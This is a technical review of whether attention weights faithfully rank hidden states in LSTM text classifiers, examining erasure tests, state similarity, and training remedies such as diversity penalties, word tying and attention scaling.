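1. State whether the test erases hidden states or deletes words, and limit the conclusion accordingly.
2. Run the classifier on each state alone, and report how many decisions no partial erasure can flip.
3. Include a random order, averaged over several runs, and the best order available. Compare models by how much of the distance between the two attention covers.
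4. Record how much of the original attention weight remains at each flip, and check whether the result depends on flips that come when almost none is left.
5. Use the same texts for every ranking, record a fraction of 1 when a decision never flips, and report each predicted class separately.
6. Count how often the state with the most attention opposes the decision.
7. Report changes in probability alongside the flips. If there are many possible outputs, name the rival in advance.
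8. Repeat the test for each new task and model.

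## Why attention ranks an ordinary LSTM's states poorly

In erasure tests on recurrent models, decisions flipped late, and in GRU models they tended to flip later when states were erased in attention order than in gradient order. A cause can explain the late flips without explaining the gap between the two orders. For example, if every state supported the decision equally, decisions would flip equally late in any order. Researchers have mainly blamed hidden states that are too similar, an encoder that spreads the evidence over most of them, and a training objective that gives a state no reason to keep representing its own word.

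### How similar the states are

Mohankumar and colleagues blame similarity. They measure it by conicity, the average cosine similarity between each hidden state and the mean of all the hidden states for that text:

$$\mathrm{conicity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{h_i \cdot \bar h}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert \bar h\rVert}, \qquad \bar h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

A value of 1 means that all the states point in the same direction. For plain LSTMs, the dataset averages ran from 0.43 to 0.77. Vectors with random directions in the same space gave much lower values:

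| Texts | Plain LSTM | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts on sport (20 Newsgroups) | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Tweets about drug reactions | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Medical records, diabetes | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| Quora question pairs | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| bAbI, one supporting statement | 0.56 | 0.19 |
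| Medical records, anemia | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| bAbI, three supporting statements | 0.43 | 0.07 |

The random values vary because each state is part of the mean it is compared with. For $n$ orthogonal vectors of equal length, conicity is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.25 for 16 words and 0.02 for 2,000. A conicity of 0.56 is therefore less remarkable for a short sentence than for a long medical record.

To see why similar states would make the weights matter little, write each state as the mean plus a deviation, $h_i = \bar h + d_i$. Then compare the context vectors that two sets of attention weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, produce from the same states:

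$$c_\alpha - c_\beta = \sum_i (\alpha_i - \beta_i)(\bar h + d_i) = \sum_i (\alpha_i - \beta_i)\, d_i$$

The mean drops out because both sets of weights sum to 1. The total variation distance between them, $\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |\alpha_i - \beta_i|$, is the amount of weight that has to move to turn one set into the other. It follows that

$$\lVert c_\alpha - c_\beta \rVert \le 2\,\mathrm{TV}\,\max_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

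If the hidden states differ only slightly, even completely reshuffling the attention weights barely moves the context vector. Mohankumar and colleagues argue this geometrically. They say that the states lie in a narrow cone and that the context vector, being an average of them, must stay inside it.

The cone isn't very narrow, though. If all the states have length 1, the length of their mean equals the conicity $\kappa$, and their root-mean-square deviation from the mean is $\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}$. This is 0.64 for a conicity of 0.77 and 0.90 for 0.43, compared with almost 1 for random directions in a long text. The similarity of states in plain LSTMs therefore shrinks the deviation by only about 10% to 36%, which is not enough by itself to make the weights unimportant.

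### Similarity along the classifier's direction

A two-class linear classifier uses only one direction in the space of hidden states, and conicity doesn't depend on which direction that is. Two invented examples show how poorly conicity can reflect the differences between states that affect the classifier's output.

- The states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a conicity of 0.995. With the classifier (0, 1), their per-state scores are 1 and −1. The attention weights decide the prediction, and erasing the heavier state always flips it.
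- Twenty-five states of length 1, all at right angles to one another, have a conicity of only 0.2. With a classifier made up entirely of ones, and the states lying along the axes, each has a per-state score of 1. No change in the weights can affect the prediction at all.

The relevant quantity is the spread of the per-state scores $z_i$. If $s_\alpha$ and $s_\beta$ are the model's scores under the two sets of weights, then

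$$|s_\alpha - s_\beta| \le \mathrm{TV}\,(\max_i z_i - \min_i z_i)$$

The spread is 2 in the first example and 0 in the second. When the states have similar lengths, high conicity makes a small spread more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

Conicity also explains the data only loosely. The plain LSTM has nearly the same conicity on the easiest bAbI questions (0.56) as on Quora question pairs (0.59). Yet in the erasure tests by Mohankumar and colleagues, its decisions flipped early in question answering and late in paraphrase detection.

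Similarity also doesn't explain why another order would do better. If all the per-state scores are equal and positive, the products $\alpha_i z_i$ have the same order as the weights, so attention gives the best possible ranking. The test can't show this, because erasing only some of the states never flips the decision. The gradient ranking can do better only if the states' scores differ and the weights don't reflect those differences.

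### States that already favour the final class

Tutek and Šnajder took a more relevant measurement. They gave all the attention in a bidirectional LSTM to one state at a time and recorded the probability this gave to the class the full model had predicted. They then averaged over all states in correctly classified texts. A state with no evidence either way would give a probability of 0.5.

| Texts | Average length in words | Additive attention | Scaled dot-product attention |
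|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 17 | 0.712 | 0.693 |
| AG News, world or business | 31 | 0.887 | 0.862 |
| Newsgroup posts on sport | 164 | 0.811 | 0.687 |
| IMDB film reviews | 234 | 0.625 | 0.590 |
| Medical records, anemia | 1,927 | 0.568 | 0.542 |

An average probability of 0.887 means that at least 77% of the states must favour the final class, because those states can give it a probability of at most 1 and the rest give it at most 0.5. The same calculation gives a minimum of only 42% for SST and 14% for the anemia records, although the true shares may be much higher. In one SST sentence that Tutek and Šnajder plot, most states, including those at neutral words, give nearly the same probability as the full model.

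Such widely shared support delays the flip under every ranking. This explains late flips well on AG News but less well on long medical records.

It may also explain why some attention heat maps highlight punctuation. Mohankumar and colleagues found that their plain LSTMs placed 28.6% of the attention on punctuation in Yelp reviews, 34.0% in Amazon reviews and 23.0% in Quora questions, although punctuation made up only 10.5% to 11.6% of the tokens. They suggest that the hidden states at punctuation marks may summarise the whole context.

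### How a recurrent network spreads the evidence

Studies of recurrent networks without attention suggest why so many states would agree. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, looked for hidden states that stay almost unchanged when the network receives no input. In LSTMs trained on Yelp reviews, these states lay roughly along a line aligned with the classifier's direction. Positive words pushed the hidden state one way along the line, negative words pushed it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it, so the network in effect kept a running total of the evidence. The slowest-fading component of the state lasted for about 1,000 words, while the average review had about 175.

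*The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2020) reports the same kind of accumulation with more classes. For three news topics, the hidden states filled a rough triangle with one corner per topic. A word like "football" moved the state towards the sports corner, and most other words barely moved it.

An invented example shows what such totals would do to attention. In "the food was delicious but the service slow", let "delicious" contribute 3, "slow" −1 and every other word 0, for a total of 2. The forward half of each hidden state holds the total up to and including its word, and the backward half holds the total from its word to the end. If the classifier adds the two halves and has no bias, each word is counted once, except the state's own word, which is counted twice:

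$$z_t = \sum_k v_k + v_t$$

Here $v_t$ is the contribution of the word at position $t$. The state at "delicious" scores 5, the state at "slow" scores 1, and the other six score 2. All eight states contribute to a "positive" decision, so erasing only some of them cannot flip it. Without an encoder, "delicious" would score 3, "slow" would score −1, and the other words would score 0, so erasing "delicious" alone would flip the decision. Serrano and Smith found the same contrast on a larger scale. When they removed the encoder, decisions flipped much sooner.

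Applying findings about these networks to attention models is an inference, because a network that classifies from its final state has to carry the evidence to the end of the text, whereas a model with attention could leave each piece of evidence where it occurred. The per-state probabilities suggest that attention models often don't leave it there.

Gradients show the mixing in attention models more directly. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) used them to measure how strongly each input word affects the length of a given hidden state. They scaled these effects to sum to 1 and computed their entropy as a share of the maximum, so 0 means one word has all the influence and 1 means all words have equal influence. Bidirectional LSTMs with ordinary attention averaged 0.71 on IMDB, 0.75 on newsgroup posts and 0.93 on SST. With sparsemax, an alternative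 to softmax that can set weights to exactly zero, the averages were similar at 0.72, 0.68 and 0.91, so forcing the model to select fewer states did little to stop the encoder mixing words. Transformers also mixed words heavily, with 0.76 on IMDB, so the problem isn't unique to recurrence.

A word's signal may spread unevenly across the hidden states. Serrano and Smith cite earlier translation work in which recurrent encoders shifted a word's signal to another position, so the attention weights were misaligned by one word.

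### Deeper LSTMs

Stacking LSTM layers gives the encoder more opportunities to mix information. Tutek and Šnajder randomly shuffled the trained attention weights among the states of LSTMs with one, two and three layers. The table shows the resulting drop in F1, a score out of 100 that balances false positives against missed cases.

| Texts | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
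| Film-review sentences (SST) | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| AG News | 3.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Newsgroup posts on sport | 14.1 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| IMDB film reviews | 13.4 | 3.8 | 1.4 |

Deeper models were less sensitive on all four datasets, and the trend was the same when all attention weights were made equal. With the trained weights, adding layers changed F1 by less than 3 points, so the lower sensitivity wasn't the result of worse models.

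Tutek and Šnajder call these results "far from conclusive" because they reused the settings from the single-layer models. Another possible explanation is that the model learned nearly equal attention weights, in which case shuffling them changes nothing, however different the states are. Tutek and Šnajder saw this in early experiments with scaled dot-product attention. With the default starting values, the weights always converged to equal values, and F1 stayed constant whatever they did to the weights. Different starting values solved the problem. The zero for three layers on newsgroup posts could have a similar cause.

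Text length also complicates comparisons between datasets. In the thesis *Extending the recurrent neural network model for improved compositional modelling of text sequences*, Tutek (2022) notes that equal weights have less effect on short texts because each important word still receives a sizeable share of the attention. With equal weights, a word gets 1/17 of the attention in an average SST sentence but less than 1/1,900 in an average anemia record. Tutek also found that changing the weights affected simple recurrent networks, which have no gates, more than LSTMs and GRUs, and attributes this to slower overfitting in the simple networks.

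### No reason to stay close to the word

A classifier is trained only to predict the right class, so the state at "delicious" doesn't have to represent "delicious" as long as the context vector leads to the right answer. Tutek and Šnajder think the lack of a word-level objective is the likely cause of unfaithful attention. Tutek distinguishes two ways a state can lose information about its word. In "lateral information leakage", information from neighbouring states overpowers the word's own, and in "vertical information blockage", the gates erase the word's information.

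To measure the loss, Tutek and Šnajder estimated the mutual information between word vectors and hidden states, which is the amount that knowing one reveals about the other. Computing it directly for continuous vectors is intractable, so they used an approximation:

1. Choose 1,000 words, either the most frequent ones or a random sample that favours frequent words.
2. Collect up to a million occurrences of these words, with the word vector and the hidden state for each.
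3. Sort the word vectors into 1,000 clusters, and separately do the same for the hidden states.
4. Replace each vector with the label of its cluster, and count how often each pair of labels occurs together.

If $a$ is the label of the word vector and $b$ the label of the hidden state, the estimate is

$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

A word has the same word vector wherever it occurs, so the measure shows roughly how well a hidden state reveals which word it belongs to. The plain models with additive attention gave these values:

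| Texts | Frequent words | Random sample | Average per-state probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts on sport | 1.57 | 1.83 | 0.811 |
| AG News | 1.94 | 2.08 | 0.887 |
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 2.32 | 2.44 | 0.712 |
| IMDB film reviews | 2.46 | 2.68 | 0.625 |
| Medical records, anemia | 3.71 | 3.78 | 0.568 |

For comparison, a model that adds the word vector to each hidden state scores between 4.3 and 5.5 on frequent words. The plain states tend to agree more with the final class on datasets where they contain less information about their own words. The two news collections are the only exceptions, but five datasets are too few to confirm the pattern, especially as they also differ in length, vocabulary and subject.

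LSTM states drift from their words even in translation models, which have to preserve far more of the input than a two-class classifier does. Ghader and Monz (2019), in *An Intrinsic Nearest Neighbor Analysis of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, listed the ten nearest neighbours of each hidden state and checked how many were also among the ten nearest neighbours of its word vector. For LSTMs the overlap was 18% from English to German and 24% from German to English, compared with 37% and 33% for transformers. The overlap was lower for the forward half of the LSTM (12%) than for the backward half (24%), and the forward half's overlap declined towards the end of the sentence.

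When a hidden state no longer encodes its input word, this weakens attention as a ranking of words more directly than as a ranking of states. Meister and colleagues compared attention with the size of the prediction's gradient for both states and words, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between −1 and 1. In bidirectional LSTMs with ordinary attention, the average correlation was between 0.77 and 0.80 for hidden states, but between 0.24 and 0.36 for input words.

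The high figures for states don't contradict the erasure results. For a two-class linear classifier, the gradient of the score with respect to a state is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial h_i} = \alpha_i\left(w + (z_i - s)\frac{\partial e_i}{\partial h_i}\right)$$

where $w$ is the classifier's direction and $e_i$ is the state's attention score before the softmax. The attention weight appears as a factor, so some correlation is built in. Taking the size of the gradient also discards its sign, so the measure can't penalise attention for giving a large weight to a state that opposes the decision.

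### Weak pressure on the weights

The training objective also has limited influence on the attention weights. Raising $e_i$ changes the model's score at the rate $\alpha_i(z_i - s)$. Training on a positive text therefore shifts attention towards states that score above the current average, but the shift is also proportional to the remaining error, $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to "positive".

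In the restaurant example with equal weights, the running totals give a score of 2.25 and a remaining error of about 0.10. Without an encoder, the score is 0.25 and the remaining error is 0.44. The state at "delicious" scores 2.75 above the average in both cases, so training pushes attention towards it more than four times as strongly without the encoder. Once every state indicates the verdict, the model is right wherever it attends, and training has little left to correct. This calculation illustrates how shared evidence can lead to badly placed weights, which similarity alone does not explain, but it is not a measurement from a trained LSTM.

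Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, propose a different cause. They argue that the pattern of weights can carry information about the class, which they call a combinatorial shortcut. To demonstrate this, they added the letters A, B, C and D to every IMDB review and let the model attend only to these letters and the first five tokens, although it computed the weights from the whole text. In a model that simply summed the weighted word vectors, 68.0% of the attention for positive reviews went to A, and 93% of the attention for negative reviews went to the other three letters. The fixed word vector for A happened to be slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", while the vectors for B, C and D were closer to "bad".

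A reader can't learn from these weights which words made the review positive. But the rest of the model did get much of its information from the letters, so the high weights may still rank the vectors faithfully. The experiment also had no LSTM before the attention layer. Shortcuts therefore better explain why attention highlights meaningless words than why it misranks hidden states.

### Evidence from interventions

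Replacing the encoder directly tests the effect of recurrence. The flips came much earlier in Serrano and Smith's non-recurrent models, which is good evidence that recurrence delays them. The effect of recurrence on the quality of the ranking is less certain, because Serrano and Smith's results without an encoder conflict with those of Chrysostomou and Aletras. The running totals are still a likely mechanism, but researchers have observed them only in networks without attention.

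Mohankumar and colleagues retrained LSTMs to have lower conicity, making their hidden states less similar, and found that removing states in order of attention then flipped decisions sooner. This is stronger evidence that their remedy works than that their explanation is correct, because retraining can also change how the states differ along the classifier's direction. They didn't report the per-state scores needed to separate this effect from that of lower conicity.

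Tutek and Šnajder retrained LSTMs to keep states closer to their words, which raised the mutual information between the two and generally lowered the per-state probabilities. The lack of a word-level objective therefore contributes to the drift and to the shared prediction. But they didn't erase states in ranked order, so the evidence that this lack affects the ranking is still indirect.

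## Training an LSTM so that its attention ranking holds

If decisions flip late because the hidden states are too similar or no longer closely reflect their words, a developer can train the LSTM to avoid this. Mohankumar and colleagues make the states less similar, Tutek and Šnajder keep each state closer to its own word vector, and Chrysostomou and Aletras multiply each attention weight by a learned score for the word. Each method produces a new model, and it succeeds if attention ranks that model's states better than it ranked the plain LSTM's, without losing too much accuracy.

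### Forcing the states apart

The Orthogonal LSTM changes how the network computes a hidden state. At each position it first computes a provisional state $\hat h_t$ in the ordinary way. It then adds up the earlier states and subtracts the part of $\hat h_t$ that points along their sum:

$$S_{t-1} = \sum_{i<t} h_i, \qquad h_t = \hat h_t - \frac{\hat h_t \cdot S_{t-1}}{S_{t-1}\cdot S_{t-1}}\, S_{t-1}$$

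The sum has the same direction as the mean, so each state is at right angles to the mean of the states before it. Two states can still be similar. But if all $n$ states have length 1, the rule fixes their conicity at $1/\sqrt{n}$, because each step adds 1 to the squared length of the sum. For a 200-word film review, that would be 0.07. Mohankumar and colleagues measured an average of 0.18 on IMDB, so the real states must differ in length.

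If an LSTM keeps a running total of the evidence, its earlier states share a component along the classifier's direction, and the subtraction removes that component from the next state. It can also remove evidence that the model needs. Suppose a review contains "excellent" twice and the provisional state is (1, 0) both times. The subtraction leaves the first state at (1, 0) but reduces the second to (0, 0), so the second contributes nothing, however much attention it gets.

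The Diversity LSTM is more flexible. It keeps the ordinary network and adds conicity to the training loss:

$$L = -\log p(y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{conicity}(h_1, \dots, h_n)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Mohankumar and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.5$ for most tasks, 0.2 for CNN articles and 0.1 for SNLI. The model can keep some similarity where this improves its predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

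The penalty lowered conicity by 71% to 93%. On seven of the 14 datasets, conicity ended up lower than it would be for vectors with random directions, for example 0.04 against 0.30 on Quora question pairs. Values that low require states that partly cancel out, but states can cancel out without each representing its own word. If eleven states equal some vector and nine equal its opposite, their conicity is 0.1, although all twenty lie on one line. The attention weights would matter a great deal in such a model, but a heat map over its words could still mislead.

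### Earlier flips

When Mohankumar and colleagues erased states in order of attention, both modified LSTMs changed their decisions much sooner than the plain LSTM did, except in paraphrase detection, where flips still tended to come late. They conclude that the top of the attention ranking now describes the decision concisely, and that the weights are therefore faithful. They also plot a random order, but they discuss only the attention order and don't say whether the gap between the two orders widened.

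A decision can flip earlier because the ranking is better or because the evidence has become concentrated in fewer states. The table uses an example text with 20 states, whose decision flips once a certain number of required states have all been erased. It shows the fraction of states erased at the flip under the best order, random order, and a ranking that is always halfway between them.

| Required states | Best order | Halfway | Random order |
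|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.53 |

Reducing the required states from 15 to one cuts the halfway ranking's fraction from 0.87 to 0.29, although the ranking is no better relative to the best possible order. Random order also flips the decision sooner, and the gap between the two doubles from 0.12 to 0.24. A wider gap therefore does not by itself show that a ranking is better, and a tester also needs to compare the ranking with the best order. Bouwman, Li and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Reproducibility study*, re-examined whether enforced diversity makes these models more transparent. Both they and Mohankumar and colleagues have released code, which would be a starting point for comparing attention rankings with the best order.

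Low conicity probably does concentrate the evidence. If the states have length 1 and their conicity is $\kappa$, the plain average of the per-state scores has a ceiling:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i = w \cdot \bar h \le \lVert w \rVert\, \kappa$$

On IMDB, the Diversity LSTM's conicity was 0.08, against 0.69 for the plain LSTM. If the classifier's direction $w$ keeps its length, the ceiling falls by 88%. The states can then no longer all score highly for the final class, so a confident prediction requires attention to select states that score far above average. The weights therefore matter to the prediction, but they don't necessarily rank the states correctly.

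The same reasoning applies to a test in which Mohankumar and colleagues randomly shuffled the attention weights among the states and measured how far the class probabilities moved. The probabilities changed significantly in both modified LSTMs but very little in the plain LSTM on several datasets. But a random shuffle gives every state an expected weight of $1/n$, so the expected score after shuffling is the unweighted average, which low conicity keeps near zero. Any confident model with low conicity should therefore be sensitive to shuffling, whether or not attention ranks its states well.

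For example, let four states have attention weights of 0.50, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05 and per-state scores of 0.3, 4, −2 and −2. The model's score is 1.55, and randomly shuffling the weights lowers the expected score to 0.08. Yet the attention ranking is imperfect, because erasing states in attention order takes two erasures to flip the decision, while erasing only the second state would also flip it.

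### Accuracy and the use of context

A model can easily keep its states distinct by ignoring context, since each state then depends only on its own word. Mohankumar and colleagues therefore also trained a model that ignores context, an MLP with attention. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Texts | Plain LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM | No context (MLP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 81.79 | 79.95 | 80.05 | 80.05 |
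| IMDB film reviews | 89.49 | 88.54 | 88.71 | 88.29 |
| Yelp reviews | 95.60 | 95.40 | 96.00 | 92.85 |
| Amazon reviews | 93.73 | 92.90 | 93.04 | 87.88 |
| Medical records, diabetes | 92.31 | 91.99 | 87.05 | 85.39 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 78.23 | 76.96 | 76.46 | 75.35 |
| bAbI, one supporting statement | 99.10 | 100.00 | 99.90 | 42.00 |
| bAbI, two | 40.10 | 40.20 | 56.10 | 33.20 |
| bAbI, three | 47.70 | 50.90 | 51.20 | 31.60 |
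| CNN news articles | 63.07 | 58.19 | 54.30 | 37.40 |

On SST, the plain LSTM is 1.74 points more accurate than the MLP, which processes each word without context, and the Diversity LSTM has none of that advantage. On IMDB, the plain LSTM's advantage is 1.20 points and the Diversity LSTM's is 0.25. The Diversity LSTM may still use context, because it and the MLP could be right about different texts. The SST differences are also uncertain, because the test set has fewer than 2,000 sentences and sampling error alone is about one point. But the Diversity LSTM has no clear advantage over the MLP on these two datasets, and the MLP's ranking of states is also a ranking of words, so someone who wants readable attention might as well use the MLP.

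On question answering, the Diversity LSTM does far better than the MLP, scoring 100% against 42% on the easiest bAbI questions. The penalty therefore doesn't prevent an LSTM from using context when the task requires it. However, the plain LSTM's decisions already flipped early in question answering, so there was less for the penalty to fix. The penalty also lowered the LSTM's score on CNN articles by nearly five points.

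The Diversity LSTM's most encouraging classification results are on Yelp, Amazon and the diabetes records, where it keeps between 86% and 95% of the plain LSTM's advantage over the MLP. It must therefore be making good use of context despite its low conicity. The Orthogonal LSTM's results vary more. It loses more than five points on the diabetes records and nearly nine on CNN articles, but gains 16 on the bAbI questions with two supporting statements.

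### Keeping each state close to its word

Tutek and Šnajder address the other suspected cause, that nothing makes a hidden state keep representing its word. The simplest remedy is to put the word vector back into the state. A residual connection uses $h_t = r_t + x_t$, where $r_t$ is the output of their bidirectional LSTM at position $t$ and $x_t$ is the word vector. Concatenation joins the two vectors end to end.

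A second remedy, tying, penalises the distance between each state and its word vector during training:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \frac{\delta}{n}\sum_{t} \lVert h_t - x_t \rVert^2$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The state needs as many entries as the word vector, so each direction of the LSTM contributes 150 numbers to match a vector of 300.

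The third remedy adds a task. The model selects 15% of the words at random and hides most of them. The same LSTM that classifies the text must then predict the original words from the states at those positions, and the combined loss is

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \eta\, L_{\text{mask}}$$

The layer that makes these predictions reuses the word vectors, which stay fixed during training. Otherwise the model might find a solution that doesn't require the states to preserve information about the input.

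Tutek and Šnajder then randomly shuffled the trained weights. The table shows how many F1 points the models with additive attention lost.

| Texts | Plain | Concatenation | Tying | Masked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 5.0 | 4.7 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
| AG News | 3.9 | 2.6 | 14.6 | 6.6 |
| Newsgroup posts on sport | 14.1 | 28.2 | 43.2 | 66.0 |
| IMDB | 13.4 | 14.0 | 43.3 | 26.5 |
| Medical records, anemia | 22.4 | 22.2 | 27.6 | 37.7 |

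When the attention weights were not shuffled, tying lowered F1 by at most 1.2 points and masked-word training lowered it by at most 2.7. Tying also worked in deeper networks. With three LSTM layers, shuffling the weights lowered the tied model's score on IMDB by 21.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the plain model.

The larger losses show that the weights matter more than before, but they are a crude measure of how much more. When Tutek and Šnajder gave every state the same weight in a tied model with dot-product attention, its F1 on the anemia records fell from 91.0 to zero, which means it correctly identified none of the positive records. That can happen if most states lie close to the boundary between the classes and their average falls slightly on the negative side for every text.

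The per-state probabilities, computed by putting all the attention on one state at a time, are more informative. They moved closer to the neutral value of 0.5.

| Texts | Plain | Residual | Tying | Masked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.712 | 0.685 | 0.586 | 0.630 |
| AG News | 0.887 | 0.822 | 0.615 | 0.695 |
| Newsgroup posts on sport | 0.811 | 0.551 | 0.577 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.625 | 0.609 | 0.533 | 0.562 |
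| Medical records, anemia | 0.568 | 0.547 | 0.531 | 0.515 |

On AG News, tying lowers the smallest possible share of states that favour the final class from 77% to 23%. This is good evidence that almost every state no longer has to favour that class, as was the case before tying, when this was one reason for late flips.

Concatenation and the residual connection both guarantee that the word vector is part of the state, but their results were weak. Concatenation changed the shuffling losses noticeably on only one dataset, and with dot-product attention the residual connection *raised* the per-state probability on four of the five. Adding the word does little if the state still encodes the prediction as well. Tying probably works better because it also penalises whatever else the state contains. Masked-word training is less dependable, since with dot-product attention it made the model slightly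 less sensitive to shuffling on SST and IMDB.

Tutek and Šnajder recommend tying or masked-word training to anyone who wants to interpret attention weights, but warn that neither is foolproof. They didn't erase states in ranked order, so the effect on the ranking itself is unknown. They also didn't compare against a context-free model such as an MLP. That comparison would be as useful here as it was for the Diversity LSTM, because perfect tying would make every state equal its word vector, and the LSTM would then ignore context.

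### Multiplying attention by a word score

Chrysostomou and Aletras leave the encoder alone and change the average. Their method, Task-Scaling, multiplies each attention weight by a score $\gamma_i$ that depends only on the word at position $i$ and is the same in every text:

$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \gamma_i\, h_i$$

There are three versions of the score. With $x_{i,d}$ as entry $d$ of the word vector, the first two are

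$$\gamma_i = u_i \sum_d x_{i,d} \quad \text{(linear)}, \qquad \gamma_i = \sum_d u_{i,d}\, x_{i,d} \quad \text{(feature-wise)}$$

The linear version learns one number $u_i$ for each word in the vocabulary, and the feature-wise version learns one for each entry of each word's vector. The convolutional version passes the linear version's scaled word vector through a small convolution and then sums the entries of the output.

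Chrysostomou and Aletras tested the rankings by deleting words. For the LSTM, the linear version had these effects:

| Ranking | Fraction deleted, plain | Fraction deleted, scaled | Top word flips the decision, plain | Top word flips the decision, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.56 | 0.48 | 6.2% | 4.8% |
| Gradient | 0.44 | 0.21 | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Product | 0.44 | 0.20 | 8.3% | 12.8% |

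The product ranking needed less than half as many deletions as before, but attention alone improved only slightly and became worse at picking the first word. It trailed the product ranking by 0.28, up from 0.12.

The formula for the average suggests why. In a two-class model with a linear classifier, the derivative of the winning class's probability is now

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial \alpha_i} = p(1-p)\,\gamma_i\,(w \cdot h_i)$$

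The gradient and product rankings therefore include the word score, while the attention ranking leaves it out. The sum multiplies a state with a weight of 0.4 and a word score of 0.5 by 0.2, but it multiplies a state with a weight of 0.1 and a word score of 5 by 0.5. A negative word score reverses a state's effect. A heat map of the raw weights leaves out these effects. A map of $\alpha_i\gamma_i$ would be the natural replacement, but Chrysostomou and Aletras tested only attention, its gradient and the product of the two.

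Their main results don't include a comparison with deleting words in random order. They report that three rankings that don't use attention, including integrated gradients, also mostly needed fewer deletions in the scaled models. So at least part of the improvement comes from the scaled models' decisions being easier to flip under any good ranking. Across all encoders and both attention formulas, the fraction of words that had to be deleted under the product ranking fell from 0.77 to 0.34 on tweets about drug reactions. On medical records it fell from 0.10 to 0.02, or from about 220 words to 44.

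This affects their comparison with other explanation methods. The product ranking in scaled models beat word omission, gradient times input and integrated gradients in 40 of 50 cases, but they applied those three methods to the unscaled models. On the tweets, for instance, integrated gradients needed 0.80 of the words in the plain LSTM with additive attention, and the product ranking needed 0.32 in the scaled one. The product ranking had also needed about 0.80 before scaling, so most of the difference probably comes from the change of model.

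### Forcing weights to zero

Another idea is to make attention select fewer states. Sparsemax replaces the softmax with the set of weights closest to the attention scores:

$$\alpha = \arg\min_{p} \sum_i (p_i - e_i)^2$$

where the weights $p_i$ must be non-negative and sum to 1. The closest set often gives many states a weight of exactly zero.

Meister and colleagues found that sparsemax improved the agreement between attention weights and other measures of the states' importance in bidirectional LSTMs. The weights' rank correlation with the size of each state's gradient rose from 0.77–0.80 to 0.97–0.98. Their rank correlation with the effect of removing each state rose from 0.49–0.79 to 0.98–0.99.

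Most of this agreement comes from the states with zero weight. Removing such a state changes nothing, and its gradient is also zero, so every measure ranks these states last. Suppose only five of 200 states have nonzero weight. All the measures agree on the order of the 975 pairs of one weighted and one unweighted state. Only ten pairs consist of two weighted states. Even if attention ranked those five states in reverse order, the correlation would be (975 − 10) / 985, or 0.98. A fair test of the ranking would include only the weighted states.

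Sparsemax also complicates the erasure test. Once the tester has erased every state with a nonzero weight, the remaining weights are all zero, so the tester can't rescale them to sum to one. Running sparsemax again on the remaining scores avoids this, but it gives weight to states that had no part in the original decision.

For the input words, the benefit was inconsistent. The correlation between attention and the words' gradients rose from 0.25 to 0.45 on SST, barely changed on newsgroup posts and fell from 0.36 to 0.31 on IMDB. The correlation also declined as Meister and colleagues increased the sparsity of models trained on IMDB. They suggest that the encoder may respond to sparse attention by spreading information to other states, but note that Treviso and Martins had found sparsity helpful under a different measure.

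### Attention on the words that matter

Mohankumar and colleagues tested whether the Diversity LSTM's weights pick out important words. For each model, they trained a second network to extract a rationale, a short selection of words from which the model could still predict the correct class. They rewarded the extractor with the probability of that class minus a penalty for length. Accuracy on the rationales alone stayed within 5% of accuracy on the full texts.

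The Diversity LSTM gave the rationales 54% more attention on average, but a longer rationale receives more attention because it contains more words. Dividing the rationale's share of attention by its share of the words corrects for this. A ratio of 1 means the rationale gets no more attention than expected from its length.

| Texts | Attention on rationale, plain | Ratio | Attention on rationale, Diversity | Ratio |
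|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.348 | 1.5 | 0.624 | 3.6 |
| IMDB | 0.472 | 2.2 | 0.761 | 4.5 |
| Yelp | 0.438 | 2.5 | 0.574 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | 0.346 | 2.1 | 0.396 | 1.7 |
| Medical records, anemia | 0.611 | 3.2 | 0.739 | 3.1 |
| Medical records, diabetes | 0.742 | 1.6 | 0.825 | 2.3 |
| Newsgroup posts on sport | 0.627 | 2.9 | 0.884 | 5.1 |
| Tweets about drug reactions | 0.284 | 1.3 | 0.764 | 2.5 |

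The ratio rose clearly on six of the eight datasets, stayed about the same on the anemia records and fell on the Amazon reviews. These results are stronger evidence for the remedy than the shuffling results, because low conicity alone wouldn't direct attention to words that are enough to make the prediction.

Punctuation's share of the attention also fell, from 28.6% to 3.1% on Yelp, from 34.0% to 13.8% on Amazon and from 23.0% to 3.4% on Quora questions. On Amazon, punctuation still received more attention than its share of the tokens. Adjectives received 49% more attention on average across the four sets of reviews.

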